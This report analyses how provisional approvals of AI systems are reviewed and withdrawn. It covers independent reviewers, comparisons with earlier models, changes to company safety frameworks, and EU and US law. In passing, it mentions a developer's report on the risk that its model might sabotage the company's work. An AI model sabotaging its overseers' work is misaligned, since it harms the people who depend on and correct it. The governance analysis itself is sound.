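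Rules fixed in advance make a decision depend less on anyone's motives. Medical researchers often agree on a stopping boundary before a trial begins and have an independent board monitor the results. In 2002 such a board recommended ending an American trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women because the excess of breast cancer had crossed the boundary. The researchers stopped the trial about three years early. The board's members had not designed the treatment, could see results that the researchers could not, and had a number to compare those results with. The hospital's limit of 118 errors works the same way. A boundary can cover only harms that somebody thought of beforehand, so a person still has to judge the others.

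Giving people credit for reversing themselves is the hardest remedy to put into practice. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the course*) found that people trust decision-makers more when they stick to a failing course. An official who changes course may therefore lose trust, and praise from a manager might not make up for it. A rule written in advance could reduce that loss. If Dr Marsh announced in 2026 that she would stop drafting at 118 errors, she would be keeping her word by stopping at 120. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test such a rule.

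One objection to outside review is that outsiders know too little. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, for example, could not tell whether the company had unpublished triggers. The auditors in Gujarat had an easier job because they could measure emissions with an instrument in a chimney. An outsider judging an AI system needs the developer to explain what a test measured and which results were left out. The people who know this are usually those who built or approved the system.

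The approver's knowledge is useful to a review even if someone else makes the decision. At the hospital, a medical director from another group could hear Dr Marsh explain her reasons and then decide on renewal. That director would have full access to the study data and the authority to refuse. The record also makes Omar Reid, the chief pharmacist, responsible for stopping the system if his own pharmacists miss too many planted errors. Someone outside his department should count the missed errors and be able to stop the system if he doesn't.

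### Who can overrule an AI developer's release

The chief executive of any large AI company can order staff to switch off a model the company hosts, so a useful test of independence is whether anyone could do so against the chief executive's wishes.

OpenAI has the clearest formal rules on who reviews the original decision. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The board's safety committee can delay or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not work for the company, and Sam Altman left the committee in 2024. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so these details may change.

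Until Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026, the policy gave release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the company's directors, so they could influence whether a decision was reversed but could not order it. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had the knowledge a reviewer needs but also a strong stake in the models he was reviewing.

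Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 assigned such reviews to internal councils, which belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so no internal reviewer could overrule him for long. A 2025 assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks found that seven included no internal audit role to check independently how well these arrangements work.

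Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies accept embedded third-party evaluators, people from other organisations who work inside the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported.

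Evaluators who work inside a company could get much of the access they need, but they have no power over a release unless the company's rules grant it. To review an earlier approval, they would need to see the original safety case, the tests that failed, the incident reports and the changes the developer has made since release. They would also need to run their own tests on the version customers are using, publish their findings without the company's permission, and take urgent concerns to someone who can suspend the model, such as OpenAI's safety committee.

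The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission follows a stricter model, stationing its own employees as inspectors at each nuclear plant. The operator must give them the same access as its regular employees and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The commission can order a plant to shut down based on what the inspectors find, and it normally moves them to another site within seven years.

The time limit is needed because embedded evaluators may come to see the company's decisions as their own. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners, some of whom worked inside the banks, had become too deferential to them. Similarly, an AI evaluator who attends the meetings before a release and raises no objection has a stake in that release when problems emerge later.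 Developers could reduce this problem by having one team of evaluators advise before release and another review the decision afterwards, with a body other than the developer choosing and paying both.

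## Approving the next version by comparison with the last

People who review an AI system usually have an earlier version to compare it with. Suppose the hospital's supplier replaces model version 4.2 with 4.3 and sends Dr Marsh test results in which the new version makes no more errors than the old one. She approved 4.2 for three wards, with a pharmacist checking every order, while its safety claim was still unresolved. If she treats approving 4.3 as a formality because it resembles 4.2, she is relying on an approval that still needed evidence.

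### The argument and its conditions

The supplier's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Version 4.2 is acceptably safe on these wards.
- Version 4.3 is no riskier than 4.2 on these wards.
- Therefore version 4.3 is acceptably safe on these wards.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A comparison also takes less work than a full assessment, and sometimes nothing better is available. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody ever formally certified, then infer that the new system is safe because it is "no worse than baseline". Lee and colleagues warn that this weakens the argument, because it depends on statistical inference from a baseline whose safety is uncertain.

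The argument is sound only if someone showed that 4.2 was safe and the evidence still holds. The comparison must also cover the harms that matter. Version 4.3 could make fewer errors overall but more errors with blood thinners, and a single average would hide the increase. The wards, users and safeguards must also stay the same. If the error rate per order is unchanged but the hospital drafts twice as many orders, about twice as many patients will be harmed.

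### How small steps add up

"No riskier" usually means "not much riskier", because no test can show that two versions are exactly equal. Suppose the hospital accepts any version that is at most 10% riskier than the one before. After ten replacements, the risk can be as high as 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original, even though each version passed its comparison.

The hospital started from 4 errors per 1,000 orders and set a limit of 5. Under the 10% rule, the rate could reach 4.4 with the first replacement, 4.84 with the second and 5.3 with the third, which is over the limit. With a new model every six months, that would take a year and a half. After five years the rule would allow a rate of up to 10.4, though the supplier's models may well improve instead.

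The hospital would also struggle to detect any single increase. It would need about 410,000 orders with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.0 to 4.4 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level, and it drafts only 30,000 a year. It could detect the total rise, from 4.0 to 10.4, with fewer than 3,000 orders from each period if it had kept the original figures and still compared new results with them.

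### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo can be unethical, so researchers often run a non-inferiority trial. They try to show that the new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin they chose in advance.

Suppose an antibiotic cures 90% of patients, 60% would recover without treatment, and a new drug passes if its cure rate is at most 10 percentage points below the previous drug's. A second drug could pass with a cure rate of 80%, a third with 70%, and a fourth with 60%, which is no better than no treatment.

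This sequence is unlikely to happen by chance, because a non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the new drug. In a standard trial, a drug that is 10 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing. If the trial is large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time, a drug that is 5 points worse still passes about 37% of the time, but three such drugs in a row pass only about 5% of the time. *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) reports simulations of long series of trials in which biocreep was rare, except when the effect of the older drug changed from one trial to the next, as it can when bacteria become resistant.

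For AI systems, that exception may be common. Attackers learn new ways around a model's safeguards, so a model that was hard to misuse when a company approved it may be easier to misuse by the time its successor arrives. A successor that is no easier to misuse than the old model is today could then be much easier to misuse than the old model was when it was approved. AI comparisons also often lack the protection of a non-inferiority trial. If a developer reports only that it found no significant difference between two models, a smaller test makes that result easier to get.

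The remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials sets the limit on how much worse a new drug may be than an older one according to the older drug's benefit over a placebo, so a drug that passes must still be better than a placebo. Researchers can also compare each new drug with the best-established treatment instead of the latest one to pass.

The hospital can keep its limit of 5 errors per 1,000 at every renewal, whatever the previous version scored. It should also keep its test orders secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train a model on them. A fixed set of tests will miss new dangers, so the hospital has to add tests over time, much as nuclear operators compare old plants with current standards. It can also tighten the limit over time, but should loosen it only through a separate decision with its own reasons.

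### Medical devices approved because they resemble others

Since 1976, a US procedure called 510(k) has let manufacturers sell a medical device after showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market through the same procedure, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device that nobody tested thoroughly. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) was not designed to establish whether devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept it and made smaller reforms.

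Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse shows what can go wrong when devices are approved by comparison with earlier ones. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 mesh devices back to two ancestors, one of which was the ProteGen Sling. The sling's manufacturer recalled it in 1999, but the recall did not cancel the clearances of devices descended from it. Randomised trials of the mesh devices appeared a median of five years after the FDA had cleared them. In 2019 the agency ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for transvaginal repair of prolapse.

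In a broader count, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices with such a predicate were about six times as likely to have a serious recall themselves as matched devices without one. Some of that difference may arise because risky kinds of device, such as ventilators, have other risky devices as predicates. The figures do not show that most descendants of recalled devices are dangerous, but they are a good reason for a reviewer to find out what happened to the predicate after its own clearance.

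For AI-enabled devices, the chain of comparisons can begin with a device that contained no AI. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a predicate without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. Only a few recalls up to then might have involved the AI itself.

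A later study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. A recall may require no more than a software update, so the count is a poor measure of injuries. Many of the devices had also been authorised too recently for problems to emerge.

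### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that frequently updates its software can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the original device. Congress allowed this in the December 2022 law that also reformed accelerated drug approval. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will test the change, what test results are required, and what new risks the change might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

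The law also requires another manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under the plan. This prevents small changes made under such plans from accumulating unnoticed from one product to the next.

The hospital could use a plan like this when the supplier retrains the model on more medication orders, and require the retrained model to make no dangerous errors in the hospital's test of 3,000 past orders. But a plan covers only changes that somebody can describe beforehand. A new general-purpose model may have abilities that its developer did not foresee, and no plan written for the old model would include tests for them.

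### Europe's reference models

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a similar shortcut. A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. For example, it may not need independent outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests of dangerous capability, apart from minor increases that do not raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models that could make the new one more dangerous.

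A reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that qualified only by resemblance has not, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for another. This prevents a chain of approvals in which only the first model was fully assessed. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or fully assess the newer model. The makers of mesh devices had no such duty when the ProteGen Sling left the market.

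However, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can be a reference model even if it has not had the full assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A chain of approvals that starts with such a model may rest on one that never met the Code's own standard. The six months are also long given how quickly developers replace models.

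### Anthropic's provisional safeguards

Anthropic's documents show how it carried one provisional decision from model to model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included stronger protection against model theft and against people with basic technical training using the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) justified this by comparison with an earlier model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been well below the danger threshold, but Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried, so the company could no longer rule out the danger. It was still evaluating the model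 and reserved the right to return to ASL-2. This is a sound use of comparison because the company treated the difference between the models as a reason not to carry over the old approval.

Some critics thought the company benefited from leaving the matter open. That March, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In a discussion titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter asked whether the provisional label meant that the company had not "technically" broken its original promise. If a duty begins when a model crosses a threshold, a company can leave open whether the duty applies by never deciding whether the model has crossed it.

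Anthropic relied on its decision about Opus 4 when it approved the next model, Opus 4.1. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Opus 4.1 was under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", like Opus 4, and referred readers to the earlier card for the reasoning. The policy required a comprehensive assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* quotes the test, which requires either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither criterion.

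This rule guarded well against creep because it compared each new model with the last one to be fully assessed, so a series of small releases would eventually trigger a new assessment. But it did not resolve the original uncertainty, so the precaution carried over to Opus 4.1 with the question behind it still unanswered.

By February 2026 the comparisons were becoming harder to make. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, supported releasing the model under ASL-3 but argued that the process was breaking down and could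 not be relied on for Opus 5.

The company also had not settled the question about weapons. Announcing a new policy that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not enough to show the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

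### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections, so a precaution for one model became a standing part of the company's plan. In this case, permanence made the safeguards stronger. The uncertain judgement that prompted them no longer affects the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3, but it still matters for whether ASL-3 is enough.

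Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 weakened this commitment by promising a delay only in some situations, which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. The policy promises no delay when competitors are close behind and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances.

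The company also replaced model-by-model assessments with a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models. Between reports, version 3.0 requires a published discussion of a new model only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model in the latest report. That reference point moves with each report, so by itself the rule would allow creep. To counter this, the company uses each report to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, not only the change since the last report. How well this limits creep depends on whether readers can compare one report's estimate with those from a year or two earlier.

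Later system cards still rely on comparison. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that catastrophic risk remained low given current safeguards. But Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a less capable model that is open to everyone may be easier to misuse. The capability comparison does not account for this difference in access, though the safeguards on Opus 4.8 may. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also found reassuring conclusions that rested on comparisons, but stressed that this did not show the model to be unsafe.

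### When the baseline is a competitor

A developer that compares its model with a competitor's can argue that anyone who wants to do harm could already use the competitor's model, so releasing its own adds little risk. This argument does not require the developer to claim that the older model is safe. A comparison with weaker models was also part of the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5.

The argument is sound if people who would misuse the new model could get the same help just as easily from another model. It fails if the other model is harder to obtain, has better safeguards or might soon be withdrawn. Using the argument repeatedly can also compound the risk. If two developers each allow themselves 10% more risk than the other's latest model, then after five releases each the risk will be about 2.6 times its starting level, even though each release added only 10% to the one before.

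Several companies have written such comparisons into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a dangerous scenario, so a second model with the same ability might not reach it. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standard, the baseline for the others falls too.

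Anthropic defends these clauses by appealing to the total risk to society. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. These are serious reasons to continue, but they are not evidence that the model is safe. The same distinction applied when the hospital considered keeping a system because it could not do without it.

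Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 partly preserves that distinction. When the company relies on a comparison with competitors because the absolute risk is high, it must acknowledge the risk and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. Someone still has to judge whether the comparison played a major role, and a company in a hurry has a reason to decide it did not.

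### Two outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. Other companies have already made stronger commitments, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

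xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. They found several commitments that had become weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testers would test the safeguards | The company "may" give outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI | The company would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
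| Google DeepMind | New tests and threat models will lead to an updated safety case | The company may update the safety case if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |

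The change to the research threshold removes a fixed baseline. If AI makes research faster every year, "historical rates" can eventually include the faster years, so a further speed-up will look smaller by comparison. Three of the other changes each make a requirement optional.

The study scored published documents, so it can't show whether practice inside the companies also changed. A company might shorten its public framework while strengthening its internal rules. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, and that some revisions may have corrected badly set commitments.

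The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) was harsher. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. It described this as moving the goalposts and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0.

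Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index's method penalises companies whose customers control the models themselves. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the graders' views than the grades do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies. The index also shows why a ranking is a poor basis for an approval. The institute again ranked Anthropic first and gave it a C+, as it had in the previous edition, although the company had since dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

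### Learning or retreat

The companies' best reply is that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure them. Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell definitively whether they had crossed them. It also argued that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had sketched for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND, for instance, judged that the strongest of its own security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

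An employee's personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. This answers the charge that the company broke a binding promise. It also confirms that outsiders who treated the pause as a firm condition were relying on a commitment the company could revise.

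A developer that has learned something and a developer that wants to avoid a costly safeguard may both rewrite a threshold and call the old one unworkable. To tell them apart, a change log would need to show:

- the old and new wording side by side, with the date and the people who approved the change;
- whether the new rule is stricter or looser, and what replaces any protection it removes;
- the evidence that prompted the change, and when the company obtained it;
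- which models were close to release at the time;
- whether any current or planned model would fail under the old rule but pass under the new one.

The last entry is the most informative because it works like a fixed baseline. The company can keep applying the old rule alongside the new one for a year and publish both results. If a model would have passed under both rules, the change probably had little to do with its release. If it would have passed only under the new rule, the company has to justify the rule and the release together.

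Anthropic partly does this. By version 3.4, in July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a list of changes with reasons. The changes do not all run in one direction. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports. The company's website also offers marked-up comparisons for several versions, but not for version 3.0, the most extensive revision, though a complete rewrite would be hard to read in that form.

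Some of the company's reasons are easier to assess than others. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial, the company disclosed it, and outsiders could later check whether the tests had improved, though a critic could call the change a reward for missing a deadline.

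The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. Eight days before it released Opus 4, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the weapons threat came mainly from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through bypassing the safeguards than through theft. That may be right, but the company did not record in its log entry whether its security would have met the broader standard, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 4 could have launched under ASL-3 without the change.

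The threshold for automated AI research raises the same difficulty. The company added it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and revised it in February, April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly accelerated research while other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. The company says that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress could simply continue. It also says the threshold is difficult to define. The July entry does not give any existing model's result under the April wording. Such a result would show whether the revision had changed a decision or only clarified a rule.

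## Working with law that arrives after the system

Developers can rewrite their own safety thresholds, as Anthropic has done several times. A statute is harder to change, so a safety condition binds more firmly once it is law. But legislators usually act after people have begun to rely on AI systems, and then have to decide what to do about those systems.

Law can make a provisional release harder to withdraw in three ways. Rules may come late, so people use a system for years before anyone has a legal duty to test it. Legislators may then exempt systems already on the market, a practice called grandfathering. An official approval may also protect its holder from a regulator who wants to withdraw it or from an injured person who sues.

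### Europe's moving deadline

The EU's AI Act imposes its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment, or AI in products that need a safety assessment under older EU law, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

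These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

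The delay also enlarged an exemption. High-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start don't have to meet them unless their design later changes significantly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording of this rule. The cutoff was 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system and is now the date on which the high-risk duties begin, presumably the separate date for each group. Companies therefore gained 16 months to release exempt stand-alone systems and two years to release exempt AI in products, although the duties for AI in products moved by only one year. Systems released in that extra time may stay exempt permanently.

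The other transitional rules have firm end dates:

- Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.
- Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video, and that were on the market before 2 August 2026, have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial.
- Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.
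- AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those used at borders, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

### A hiring system released two days early

Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants with another developer's language model. It sells the first copy to a supermarket chain on 30 November 2027 and later sells the same product to a city council.

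| Date | Event | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2027 | First sale, to the supermarket chain | Not yet in force |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties begin for stand-alone systems | None for this software; a rival product released that day must meet them all |
| During 2028 | The company sells 500 more copies, one of them to the council | Still none |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities | The council's system must comply |
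| After August 2030 | The supermarket chain keeps its unchanged copy | None, with no end date |
| Whenever the design changes significantly | For example, the company adds automatic scoring of video interviews | All of them, including a conformity assessment |

The copies sold in 2028 are exempt because the date of the first copy applies to all of them. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a company that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit in time can keep selling others of the same type and model without additional certification. A company could therefore secure the exemption with a single early customer, before most users have the system and most of the possible harm can occur.

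In the meantime, the Act's outright prohibitions apply to the software whatever its release date, and so do data protection and employment discrimination law. The developer of the language model has its own duties, but they don't cover the ranking software built on it.

The exemption covers "operators", which includes organisations that use a system as well as its provider. The supermarket chain would therefore not have to assign trained people to oversee the rankings. Read literally, the rule frees exempt operators from almost the whole Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, so regulators would hear least about the systems that nobody had to assess.

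### What counts as a significant change

In a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act, legislators gave continuity of use and legal certainty as reasons for the exemption. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital also covers changes in a system's intended purpose and equates "significant change" with the Act's term "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

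This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems, because they never had an original assessment. On a strict reading, no change was planned for, so even a modest update might meet the definition if it affected accuracy or oversight. A supplier would argue instead that an update is routine if the product still does the same job. The supplier judges this first, and a regulator may not learn of the update.

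The best defence of the rule is that AI products change quickly. If the hiring company replaced its language model every six months, the exemption might end within a year. But the rule also rewards the company for keeping the old model, even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes, or for splitting a large change into updates that each look minor.

This problem has a longer history in American air pollution law. In the 1970s, Congress set strict standards for new power plants under the Clean Air Act and exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. Legislators expected the old plants to retire, but many owners kept them running for decades, replacing worn parts under an exception for routine maintenance. In 1999 the federal government sued seven utility companies, arguing that some of this work was major modification done without the required pollution controls. The lawsuits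 took years. The owner of a hiring program, like the owner of a coal plant, can keep a valuable exemption by describing a change as small.

### Who can remove a system or model from the European market

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, hold the general power over AI systems. When an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can order the operator to correct the fault, withdraw the system from sale or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days to comply. If the operator fails to act, the authority can itself restrict the system, and other member states and the Commission can object to the restriction.

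Even if a high-risk system complies with the Act, an authority that finds it dangerous must require the operator to remove the danger. But if exempt systems lie outside the Act, an authority might be unable to use these powers against them and would have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection or product safety.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The hiring software runs on another developer's model, so it would normally fall to a national authority. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It has to send a company its preliminary findings before it finds that the company has broken the rules, and notify a country's authority before it withdraws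 a system from that country's market. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. Under rules set by the European Parliament and Council, the Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the information behind the decision was incomplete or wrong. This is a good model for any conditional approval because the company gets a settled answer and the regulator keeps specific grounds for revisiting it.

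For general-purpose models, the Commission can require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its officials may first open a dialogue with the provider. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. These powers began on 2 August 2026. By October, no well-known case had emerged of an authority withdrawing a model or system under the Act. But two months is too short to judge whether the Commission is willing to use its powers, and most high-risk duties had yet to begin.

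### Taking back a licence in the United States

Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), US federal agencies must tell a licence holder in writing what facts or conduct may justify revoking or suspending the licence, and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance, before they act. They can skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The Act's definition of a licence includes certificates, approvals and other forms of permission.

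Suppose a federal agency had licensed the hospital's drafting system on condition that the supplier report errors every month. If the reports stopped, the agency would normally have to warn the supplier, which could keep its licence by sending them. This second chance makes sense for late paperwork but works poorly if the reports arrive on time and show that the system injures patients, since the supplier may have complied with every requirement. An agency that wants to revoke a licence for bad results should therefore make the error limit a requirement, as the hospital did.

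A second rule weakens expiry dates. Under *5 U.S.C. § 558* (FindLaw), if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity has made a "timely and sufficient" renewal application under the agency's rules, the licence does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. If the agency took a year after the expiry date to decide, a one-year licence would last two years. European drug companies have similar protection while they wait for a renewal decision. Under the hospital's own approval, by contrast, the software switches off unless Dr Marsh signs.

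The words "sufficient" and "in accordance with agency rules" give an agency some discretion over what a renewal application must contain. The agency could treat an application as complete only if it includes the finished safety study. A supplier that had not done the study would then be unable to keep its licence in force by applying for renewal. Courts might still ask whether such a rule was reasonable, particularly if the study was late for reasons outside the supplier's control.

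Congress can also let an agency act faster in a particular industry. Under *7 USC 252* (OpenJurist), a law on agricultural warehouses, the government must give notice and a chance for a hearing before it revokes a licence, but it has a separate power to suspend one temporarily.

### No federal licence to revoke

These protections matter only if a federal agency licenses AI, and in 2026 none licensed frontier models as such. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model had advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. They could then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

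The order contains no procedure for withdrawing a model. It also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. An official who tested a model under the framework and disliked the results therefore could not block its release by refusing approval under the order. However, the order leaves other legal powers intact, including export controls, which the government applied to Claude Fable 5.

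On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, so it cannot give the government the power to order a model off the market. An auditor's critical report could still persuade a company's board to withdraw a model.

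### Approval as a defence in court

If an approval protects the developer from lawsuits, it can also stay in force after the evidence stops supporting it. Victims who sue can obtain internal documents and reveal failures, so this protection may remove a source of evidence as well as a cost to the developer. It also gives the developer another reason to resist losing the approval.

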